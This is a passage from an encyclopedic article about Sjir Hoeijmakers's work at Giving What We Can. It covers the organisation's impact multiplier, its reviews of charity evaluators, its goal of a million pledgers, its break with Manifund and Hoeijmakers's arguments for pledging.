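Hoeijmakers thanked Tan for asking "good, challenging questions" and hoped that CEARCH and others would evaluate more effective giving organisations. CEARCH had refused to let Giving What We Can evaluate it that year, to avoid a conflict of interest. Vasco Grilo, who had commented on the method of the first evaluation, later recalculated the 2023–2024 multiplier from Giving What We Can's data. He got 8.3 and 9.2 with two models of how donations change over time, and thought that Whitfield had overestimated how quickly donations fall at first.

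Grilo and Whitfield also disagreed about how high the multiplier should be. In the discussion of *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026), Whitfield said Giving What We Can aims for at least 5, both on average and for each new activity. It no longer aspires to 30, because a multiplier that high probably means leaving good opportunities unfunded. Grilo replied that Giving What We Can should keep spending until an extra dollar causes only one extra dollar in donations. That would be right if the multiplier measured everything that matters, but Whitfield pointed out that it treats all effective charities as equally good, and few donors do. In 2020–2022, slightly less than 10% of recorded donations went to animal welfare. If that share has not changed, a donor who cares only about animals would put the 2025 multiplier below 1. A target of 5 also leaves room for error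 in the surveys.

### The post about misconceptions

In *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge*, Alana HF (2024) argued that people who already give 10% should still sign the pledge because they might inspire others. The original version, published in May 2024, claimed that inspiring one person to sign would double your impact and inspiring two would triple it. Hoeijmakers's team had not checked this claim before publication.

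Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the new pledger deserves much of the credit, and that a person's impact includes more than donations. Alana HF answered that the doubling was only a rough approximation for cases where the new pledger would not otherwise have heard of the pledge. But Alana HF removed the claim two days after publication.

Hoeijmakers agreed that the post fell short of the organisation's standards and apologised. He explained that the research team usually reviewed public claims about impact but had missed this one, partly because the topic had not seemed to involve research. He promised to tighten the process and reviewed the post himself. His team knew the objection well. Whitfield later credited Giving What We Can with only a third of what its pledgers gave, and a friend who recommends the pledge has to share the credit for that third with the organisation.

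### Why evaluators need checking

Donors who cannot judge charities usually cannot judge charity evaluators either. Giving What We Can counted more than a dozen organisations that compare charities or make grants based on impact, and some recommended different charities for the same problem. Until 2023, it chose among them mainly by reputation and by whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors. The choice of evaluator can matter a great deal because estimates depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, as Hoeijmakers's work at Founders Pledge had shown.

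Giving What We Can reviews evaluators to decide whether it can justify relying on them, ideally after comparing each with another in the same field. The main criterion is marginal cost-effectiveness, or how much good the next donation would do. Researchers start with general questions, then choose the few whose answers would decide the matter and ask the evaluator to comment on them. For the Animal Welfare Fund, for example, they asked whether its system for grading applications tracked marginal cost-effectiveness. They stop when they can defend a decision, even if they have not examined everything.

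For the 2023 round, Hoeijmakers's team chose two evaluators to review in each of three fields: global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. It surveyed 16 effective giving organisations about which reviews would help them, and gave priority to evaluators its donors already followed. Each review took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence, but by 2025 the team was spending about twenty days on each.

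| Round | Evaluator or fund | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GiveWell | Rely on it |
| 2023 | Happier Lives Institute | Review stopped early |
| 2023 | Animal Welfare Fund | Recommend |
| 2023 | Animal Charity Evaluators, charity recommendations | Do not rely on them |
| 2023 | Animal Charity Evaluators, Movement Grants | Do not recommend |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Recommend |
| 2023 | Longview's Longtermism Fund | Recommend |
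| 2024 | Founders Pledge Global Health and Development Fund | Do not recommend |
| 2024 | Animal Charity Evaluators, Movement Grants | Recommend |
| 2024 | Animal Charity Evaluators, charity recommendations | Do not rely on them |
| 2025 | GiveWell | Continue to rely on it |
| 2025 | Happier Lives Institute | Do not rely on it yet |

### Global health

GiveWell did best in Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. The team reported only minor problems in the substance of GiveWell's reasoning and no sign of exaggeration, but noted that much depended on subjective judgement, especially in comparing lives saved with lives improved. In 2025 the team checked GiveWell's work on one recommended charity and two grants and found that its quality had not declined.

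GiveWell then became the standard for the rest of the field. The Founders Pledge fund aims for grants at least ten times as cost-effective as giving people cash. According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, some of the fund's rough calculations contained errors or poorly justified inputs, and correcting them could take a grant below that level. The senior researcher who managed the fund had also just left, and Giving What We Can's team saw too little peer review to be sure that the quality would last. The team credited the fund with supporting several promising organisations before GiveWell did. Hoeijmakers had previously worked for Founders Pledge, which could have led to favouritism, but the team decided against the fund.

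The decision on the Happier Lives Institute was closer. The institute recommends charities by how much they raise people's well-being, and favours treatment for depression. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* explains that the institute had used different assumptions for different charities. The team applied the assumptions from a recent analysis of malnutrition treatment to the institute's older model of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The nets then came out about as cost-effective as the institute's top choices. The team also worried that the institute gave too little weight to low attendance and weak results at Friendship Bench, one of the therapy charities.

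The institute replied under Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. It agreed that its assumptions should be consistent and promised to revisit the malaria model, but thought it too early to conclude that nets greatly improve lives as well as saving them. Researchers have measured therapy's effect on well-being directly, but have to infer much of the effect of nets. The institute was unsure, for instance, whether a 1% rise in income for 40 years improves well-being as much as a 40% rise for one year. This is a fair defence of its charities, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, because an evaluator that uses inconsistent assumptions to compare two charities cannot reliably say which is better, whatever the true effect of nets.

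### Animal welfare and catastrophic risks

In 2023 the team judged that Animal Charity Evaluators paid too little attention to what additional donations would achieve. It still expected any charity on the evaluator's list to be far better than an animal charity chosen at random. Animal Charity Evaluators was disappointed but welcomed criticism that it rarely receives, and changed how it awarded its Movement Grants. Whitfield (2024) explained in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024* why Giving What We Can now recommended the grants and would give them half the money in its own animal welfare fund. The team had found that the grants were better chosen and that neglected countries received more attention. Animal Charity Evaluators, replying to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, was delighted by the decision. The team was still not convinced that the evaluator's charity recommendations gave enough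 weight to scale and marginal cost-effectiveness.

In the same round, the team withdrew a recommendation it had made as an exception a year earlier, in 2023, for The Humane League's campaigns to improve conditions for chickens. It had not investigated the charity itself, and had relied on four pieces of evidence, including research by Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy. The team withdrew the recommendation because that evidence was out of date, and stressed that it had found nothing wrong with the charity's work.

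The recommendations on catastrophic risks rest on weaker comparisons. A new global health fund has to compete with GiveWell, but there was no comparable standard for catastrophic risk funds, so a recommendation means less. The team found good applicants and a sound basic process at the Long-Term Future Fund, but also slow replies and thin records of why it made its grants. It found solid grantmaking at Longview, could not justify preferring either fund, and knew of no clearly better option. Giving What We Can had itself started the Longview fund in 2022. The team acknowledged such conflicts of interest and considered them almost unavoidable in such a small field. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, only nine publicly accessible evaluators have the equivalent of three or more full-time staff on evaluation or grantmaking.

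Small numbers also limit how much donors can learn from the reviews. In November 2023 Giving What We Can invited questions about the reviews, and one reader asked which fund it would choose for someone with $1 million and no preference between causes. The reviews compare evaluators only within a field and leave the choice of field to the donor, although that choice may matter more than the choice of evaluator.

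After the 2025 round, the team planned to re-examine both catastrophic-risk funds and the Animal Welfare Fund, which it had last reviewed in 2023. It had dropped The Humane League sooner, reasoning that individual charities change faster than evaluators. That is probably true in general, but the team had counted a single researcher's departure against the Founders Pledge fund.

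## Chief executive of Giving What We Can, 2024 to 2026: strategy and public case for giving

Hoeijmakers was acting chief executive of Giving What We Can in 2024 while Luke Freeman, who had led the organisation since 2020, was on parental leave. Freeman then decided to step down, partly for personal reasons and partly because the organisation had just separated from Effective Ventures. Hoeijmakers took over as interim chief executive on 2 September and later got the job permanently.

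Giving What We Can had been part of Effective Ventures since 2011, when it and 80,000 Hours formed the body that now has that name. Effective Ventures had grown to house more than ten projects on a broad range of issues, while Giving What We Can wanted to concentrate on making effective giving a cultural norm. After the separation, Giving What We Can had new legal entities in the United States, Britain and Canada, each with a board. Kozak, Wilks and colleagues write in *Announcing Sjir Hoeijmakers as the new CEO of Giving What We Can* that a search committee interviewed five final candidates and asked staff, funders and partners for their views. The boards voted unanimously for Hoeijmakers in November 2024.

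Freeman had roughly doubled the number of 10% Pledges and hoped to reach 10,000 by the end of 2024. The organisation reached 10,000 in 2025, and by then Hoeijmakers was aiming for one million.

### A million pledgers

In April 2025 Giving What We Can adopted a long-term goal of one million pledgers giving $3 billion a year to high-impact charities. *Announcing our 2025 strategy* describes this as about 100 times the organisation's scale at the time. The number of pledgers would need to grow by about that much, but donations would need to grow only about sixtyfold, from nearly $50 million a year. The organisation also equated the goal with saving nearly a million lives a year. At the $5,000 per life that Hoeijmakers quotes in interviews, $3 billion would save 600,000 lives, and only if all of it went to charities that save lives at that cost.

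To concentrate on pledges, the organisation closed or handed over ten other projects, including its Canadian branch and a lottery in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) explained that the organisation had been spreading itself too thinly to do excellent work. Giving What We Can still thought many of the projects had potential and invited others to take them on. Asked how much time and money the projects had taken, Hoeijmakers guessed "a few percentage points across the board".

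He also explained that an earlier version of the strategy had set a date for reaching a million pledgers, but the organisation removed it because it was so uncertain. When pressed, he said 10 to 15 years. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), published in February, again included a date. It set a target of about 1,500 new 10% Pledges in 2026, about 40% more than in 2025, and said this put the organisation on course to reach its goal by 2040. When the strategy was published, the organisation had 10,000 pledgers, had recorded more than $500 million in donations since it began, and had grown from 10 to 16 core staff. The number of pledgers has since passed 11,000.

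Max, the chief growth officer, told a reader that there had been 1,080 new pledges in 2025 and that the 40% applied to new pledges, not to the total. The table shows what happens if new pledges grow by 40% every year and nobody leaves.

| Year | New pledges | Pledgers at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| 2026 | 1,500 | 11,500 |
| 2028 | 3,000 | 16,600 |
| 2030 | 5,800 | 26,500 |
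| 2035 | 31,000 | 116,000 |
| 2040 | 168,000 | 594,000 |
| 2042 | 329,000 | 1,159,000 |

If new pledges grow by 40% a year, the total passes a million in 2042. Reaching a million by the end of 2040 would take growth of about 46% a year. A two-year delay would hardly matter, but fifteen years of 40% growth is hard to believe when new pledges grew by 24% in 2025 and had fallen in the years before. According to Max, meeting the 2026 target would only roughly match the organisation's best year so far.

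Giving What We Can's nearer target, which it hopes to reach by the end of 2028, is more than 20,000 pledgers. This is harder to reconcile with the growth rate, since growth of 40% would give it only 16,600. It would need nearly 70% a year, unless the target includes Trial Pledges. The date also seems to have slipped, since Longterm Wiki's *Announcing Our 2025 Strategy*, a summary of the previous year's plan, lists the aim of doubling the number of pledgers by the end of 2027.

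Booths at effective altruism conferences and partnerships with other organisations brought in about 30% of new pledges in 2025. Those conferences have a limited number of attendees, so the organisation is trying booths elsewhere and making long videos, hoping to repeat the success of AI in Context, a video series about AI. Max reported that most views of one video came through YouTube's recommendations, not from supporters sharing it, and that its fundraiser had attracted many first-time donors.

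The financial half of the goal works out at $3,000 a year per pledger. That is close to Whitfield's estimate of $100,000 over 35 years. The estimate already allows for people who stop giving, but not all of that money goes to highly effective charities. The plan can therefore work even if some people stop giving, but only if people recruited from far outside effective altruism give about as much as the early members.

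Nobody knows how many pledgers keep the pledge, because Giving What We Can sees the donations of only about 30% of them. In *Can you do 100x more good?*, an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking, Greenberg (2025) asked Hoeijmakers for his best guess, which was 20% to 50%. He then widened the range to between 20% and 80%. He had become more pessimistic because few of the pledgers who record no donations had answered a follow-up survey, and hardly any of those who answered had fulfilled the pledge.

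Hoeijmakers argued that the pledge would be worth spreading even if only 20% fulfilled it, because the average of $100,000 counts everyone without records as giving nothing. This is slightly wrong, since Whitfield's figure includes some unrecorded donations, but the error barely weakens the argument about money. However, Hoeijmakers also wants the pledge to become a social norm, and a low rate of fulfilment would be a serious problem for that goal. He told Greenberg that the pledge is only as inspiring as its community, and in 2026 the organisation made fulfilment a priority. It plans to make recording easier and to contact pledgers who record nothing.

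### Coordinating other organisations

Giving What We Can also helps dozens of other organisations that promote effective giving to work together. After their annual summit in 2026, Hoeijmakers and Moore set out how much of this it would do over the following year (Lucas Moore manages its partnerships). They had considered expanding the work, perhaps into a separate coordinating body, and had considered dropping it. They settled on three services that the organisation already provided:

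- meetings, namely the summit and a forum for charity evaluators;
- shared information, such as an annual survey and private spreadsheets of how much money each organisation moves;
- quality control, through its reviews of evaluators and a toolkit for measuring impact.

They left other gaps for others to fill, including research on cause prioritisation, recruitment, accreditation and a way to redirect money quickly in a crisis. They also asked other organisations to compete with Giving What We Can in reviewing evaluators, because it could not do all the reviewing itself. At the summit, they had found that the sessions they planned on subjects they knew little about were the least useful part, and that participants got most from meeting one another.

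Hoeijmakers and Moore said they might hand over some of the work if a better-placed organisation appeared, if others lost trust in Giving What We Can, or if it had to evaluate one of its own funders. They would also reconsider the arrangement if either of them left, because much of the trust and knowledge behind the work is theirs.

One donor disagreed with the plan, arguing that Giving What We Can should do far more to keep in touch with donors, or help charities do so. The donor had supported two charities through its website, remembered receiving only automated receipts, and had since switched to giving directly to another organisation. Giving What We Can apologised and replied that the plan covered only coordination, a small part of its work. It added that over the past year staff had begun contacting donors personally and reporting more on what their donations achieved. The donor accepted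 this. The complaint had little to do with coordination, but it mattered for the 2026 strategy, which relies on the website to keep pledgers giving and on voluntary tips from donors to help pay for the organisation.

### The break with Manifund

In September 2026 Hoeijmakers had to decide whether to keep working with Manifund, a website where people seek funding for charitable projects, after it hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research. Derschowitz (2026) recounts in *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after it emerged that billions of dollars of its customers' money had secretly gone to Alameda. Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy and went to prison.

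*Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) argued for hiring her. Ellison had used the pseudonym "Carol" at Manifund for two months, and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, apologised for this. He wrote that he believed in redemption and that Ellison had admitted her faults, helped to repay creditors and served her sentence. He added that Manifund needed skilled people and that she had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions. He also felt indebted to FTX's charitable fund, which had supported his earlier work. He later explained that this was why he had been willing to consider her, but that he hired her because she did well in an interview and a trial period. Ellison apologised again for what she had done and said she understood why people might not want to work with her.

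Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that he believed in second chances too, but that people have to earn back the trust of a community they have harmed. He thought it was wrong to move so soon from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over charitable money, and said his organisation would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events. He had run the American arm of Effective Ventures after the collapse, while its projects, which then included Giving What We Can, dealt with the damage.

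Hoeijmakers agreed with Robinson. He said Giving What We Can would not collaborate with Manifund or refer to it positively until trust was restored, and that he had told Chen so individually. He did not say what would restore it. Chen has since discussed returning money linked to FTX, but worried that most people would still refuse to work with Manifund.

### Doing 100 times more good

In interviews, Hoeijmakers argues that many people, perhaps most, could do 100 times as much good with their money as they do now, by their own values. Greenberg pointed out that the ratio depends on how much good a person's money already does, since someone whose donations achieve nothing could do infinitely better. Hoeijmakers agreed that the ratio varies and said it might be 10 for one donor and 10,000 for another.

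One of his examples is the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of severely ill children for about $10,000 each. The same money could save two children from dying of malaria or another preventable disease. Switching would do 100 times more good only if saving a life is worth at least 50 wishes, a value judgement that many people would accept.

When talking to Singer, he made a comparison that avoids this problem by counting years of life. Rich countries readily spend $50,000 to extend a life by one year, while $5,000 can save a child who may live another 50 years. That is $100 a year, or 500 times cheaper. However, the $50,000 figure is for healthcare spending, so it is little guide to how effective people's current donations are.

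For animals, he compares the $3,000 it costs to keep one cat or dog in a shelter for a year with campaigns that could keep 30,000 chickens out of cages for a year. The campaigns do at least 100 times more good if a year out of a cage for a chicken is worth 1/300 of a year in a shelter for a dog. On climate change, he compares good carbon offsets, at about $100 a ton, with policy work that seems to have cut emissions for less than $1 a ton, though he warns that such estimates are difficult.

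Hoeijmakers also derives the figure from five principles: give where money is most needed, use independent evidence, compare costs, consider who deserves moral concern, and look for leverage. He told Greenberg that each can often multiply a donor's impact by ten, so two that do not overlap are enough. He acknowledged that some do overlap. A donor who switches from Make-A-Wish to bed nets, for example, follows the principles about need and cost at the same time but gets the benefit only once. This overlap weakens the calculation, so the individual comparisons are better evidence for the claim.

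Hoeijmakers uses "leverage" to mean getting governments or other donors to spend better. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, for example, showed officials in Malawi that paint still contained lead and persuaded them to enforce an existing rule. Greenberg objected that large budgets can be very hard to influence. Hoeijmakers replied that evaluators multiply the likely benefit by the chance of success, although they often have to judge that chance subjectively.

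He also said that inspiring one other person to give the same amount might double a donor's impact, but added that this involved some assumptions. Eighteen months earlier, Alana HF had removed much the same claim from the post about misconceptions after readers objected.

Hoeijmakers argues that donors should rely on evaluators because charities compete for donations by persuading donors, who rarely see the results. As a junior researcher at Founders Pledge, he himself wanted to reject Bandhan, an Indian charity for very poor women, because its website looked as if it dated from the 1990s. His manager told him to talk to someone who knew its work. Founders Pledge later recommended Bandhan, and members gave it more than $1 million.

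### Three budgets and a promise

Greenberg suggested that comparisons like these make people feel guilty about ordinary kindness. Hoeijmakers answered that donors can keep three budgets: one for themselves and those close to them, one for causes they feel strongly about, and one for doing the most good. He wants people to put something into the third, and that money could come from what they spend on restaurant meals or holidays instead of what they give to Make-A-Wish.

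Greenberg asked why they should not move the whole charity budget into the third. Hoeijmakers called this a fair challenge. He still sponsors friends in charity races, partly for the friendship, and thinks the greatest gains will come from people who currently give nothing effectively. That is a sensible way to recruit donors, but it doesn't answer Greenberg's question, because if a dollar really does 100 times more good in one budget than in another, the choice between them matters a great deal.

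Hoeijmakers gave three reasons for making a pledge instead of donating without one: it holds people to their intentions, makes giving more enjoyable because they have already set the money aside, and encourages others. More than 10% of new pledges come from people who heard about the pledge from friends or family who had signed it, and more than 20% from people who follow a public figure who has. For his birthday, Hoeijmakers once asked his friends to each give him 30 minutes to talk about effective giving, and six of them later pledged.

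He also cited an experiment at Maastricht University by Paul Smeets and Janis Kesternich. Some participants first pledged an amount and decided a week later how much to give and to which of two charities. They gave about 40% more than people who decided everything at once, and all the extra money went to the more effective charity. Hoeijmakers stressed that this was a laboratory study of a couple of hundred people and that the researchers were testing the idea in a real setting.

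Greenberg has not pledged, because he expects to become wiser and sees no reason to constrain his future self, whose judgement he trusts more. Hoeijmakers, who has pledged 20% of his income and gives about 50%, sympathised but said he could hardly imagine ever wanting to give less than 20%. He also said that people can withdraw for good reason, and borrowed an example from Toby Ord. If a parent has promised to collect a neighbour's children from school but hears that their own house is on fire, nobody would blame them for turning back. This answers the fear of being trapped by a promise, but someone as confident as Greenberg of acting well without a pledge still has little to gain from making one, except as an example to others.

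### People who already work on the problem

Many people in effective altruism already spend their careers on the problems they care about, often for less than they could earn elsewhere. In *Sjir Hoeijmakers on a small commitment that will help millions of animals*, an episode of the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, the host asked whether animal advocates who do this should also donate. Hoeijmakers said he would recommend it to most people who work full time on a cause, and thought exceptions were quite rare.

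He argued that giving and direct work support each other. Choosing where to donate each year makes people look beyond their own specialism and reconsider which problems matter most. Donating also gives them something to rely on when their work may achieve nothing. The host said he and his partner remind each other of this on bad days at work.

The cause also receives little money, so extra donations can achieve a lot. Hoeijmakers estimated that about $100 million a year, perhaps less, is spent fighting factory farming, and the host corrected the figure to between $200 million and $300 million. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the size of the industry.

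These are good reasons to consider a pledge, but most concern motivation and would apply equally to a smaller share of income. An advocate who has taken a large pay cut is already giving up money for the cause, and giving another 10% could make it harder to stay in the job. Hoeijmakers accepts that 10% is too much for some people, including some in the richest tenth of the world's population, which someone in the United States enters at about $23,000 a year after tax. He suggests they take a Trial Pledge, which can be as little as 1% of income for six months.
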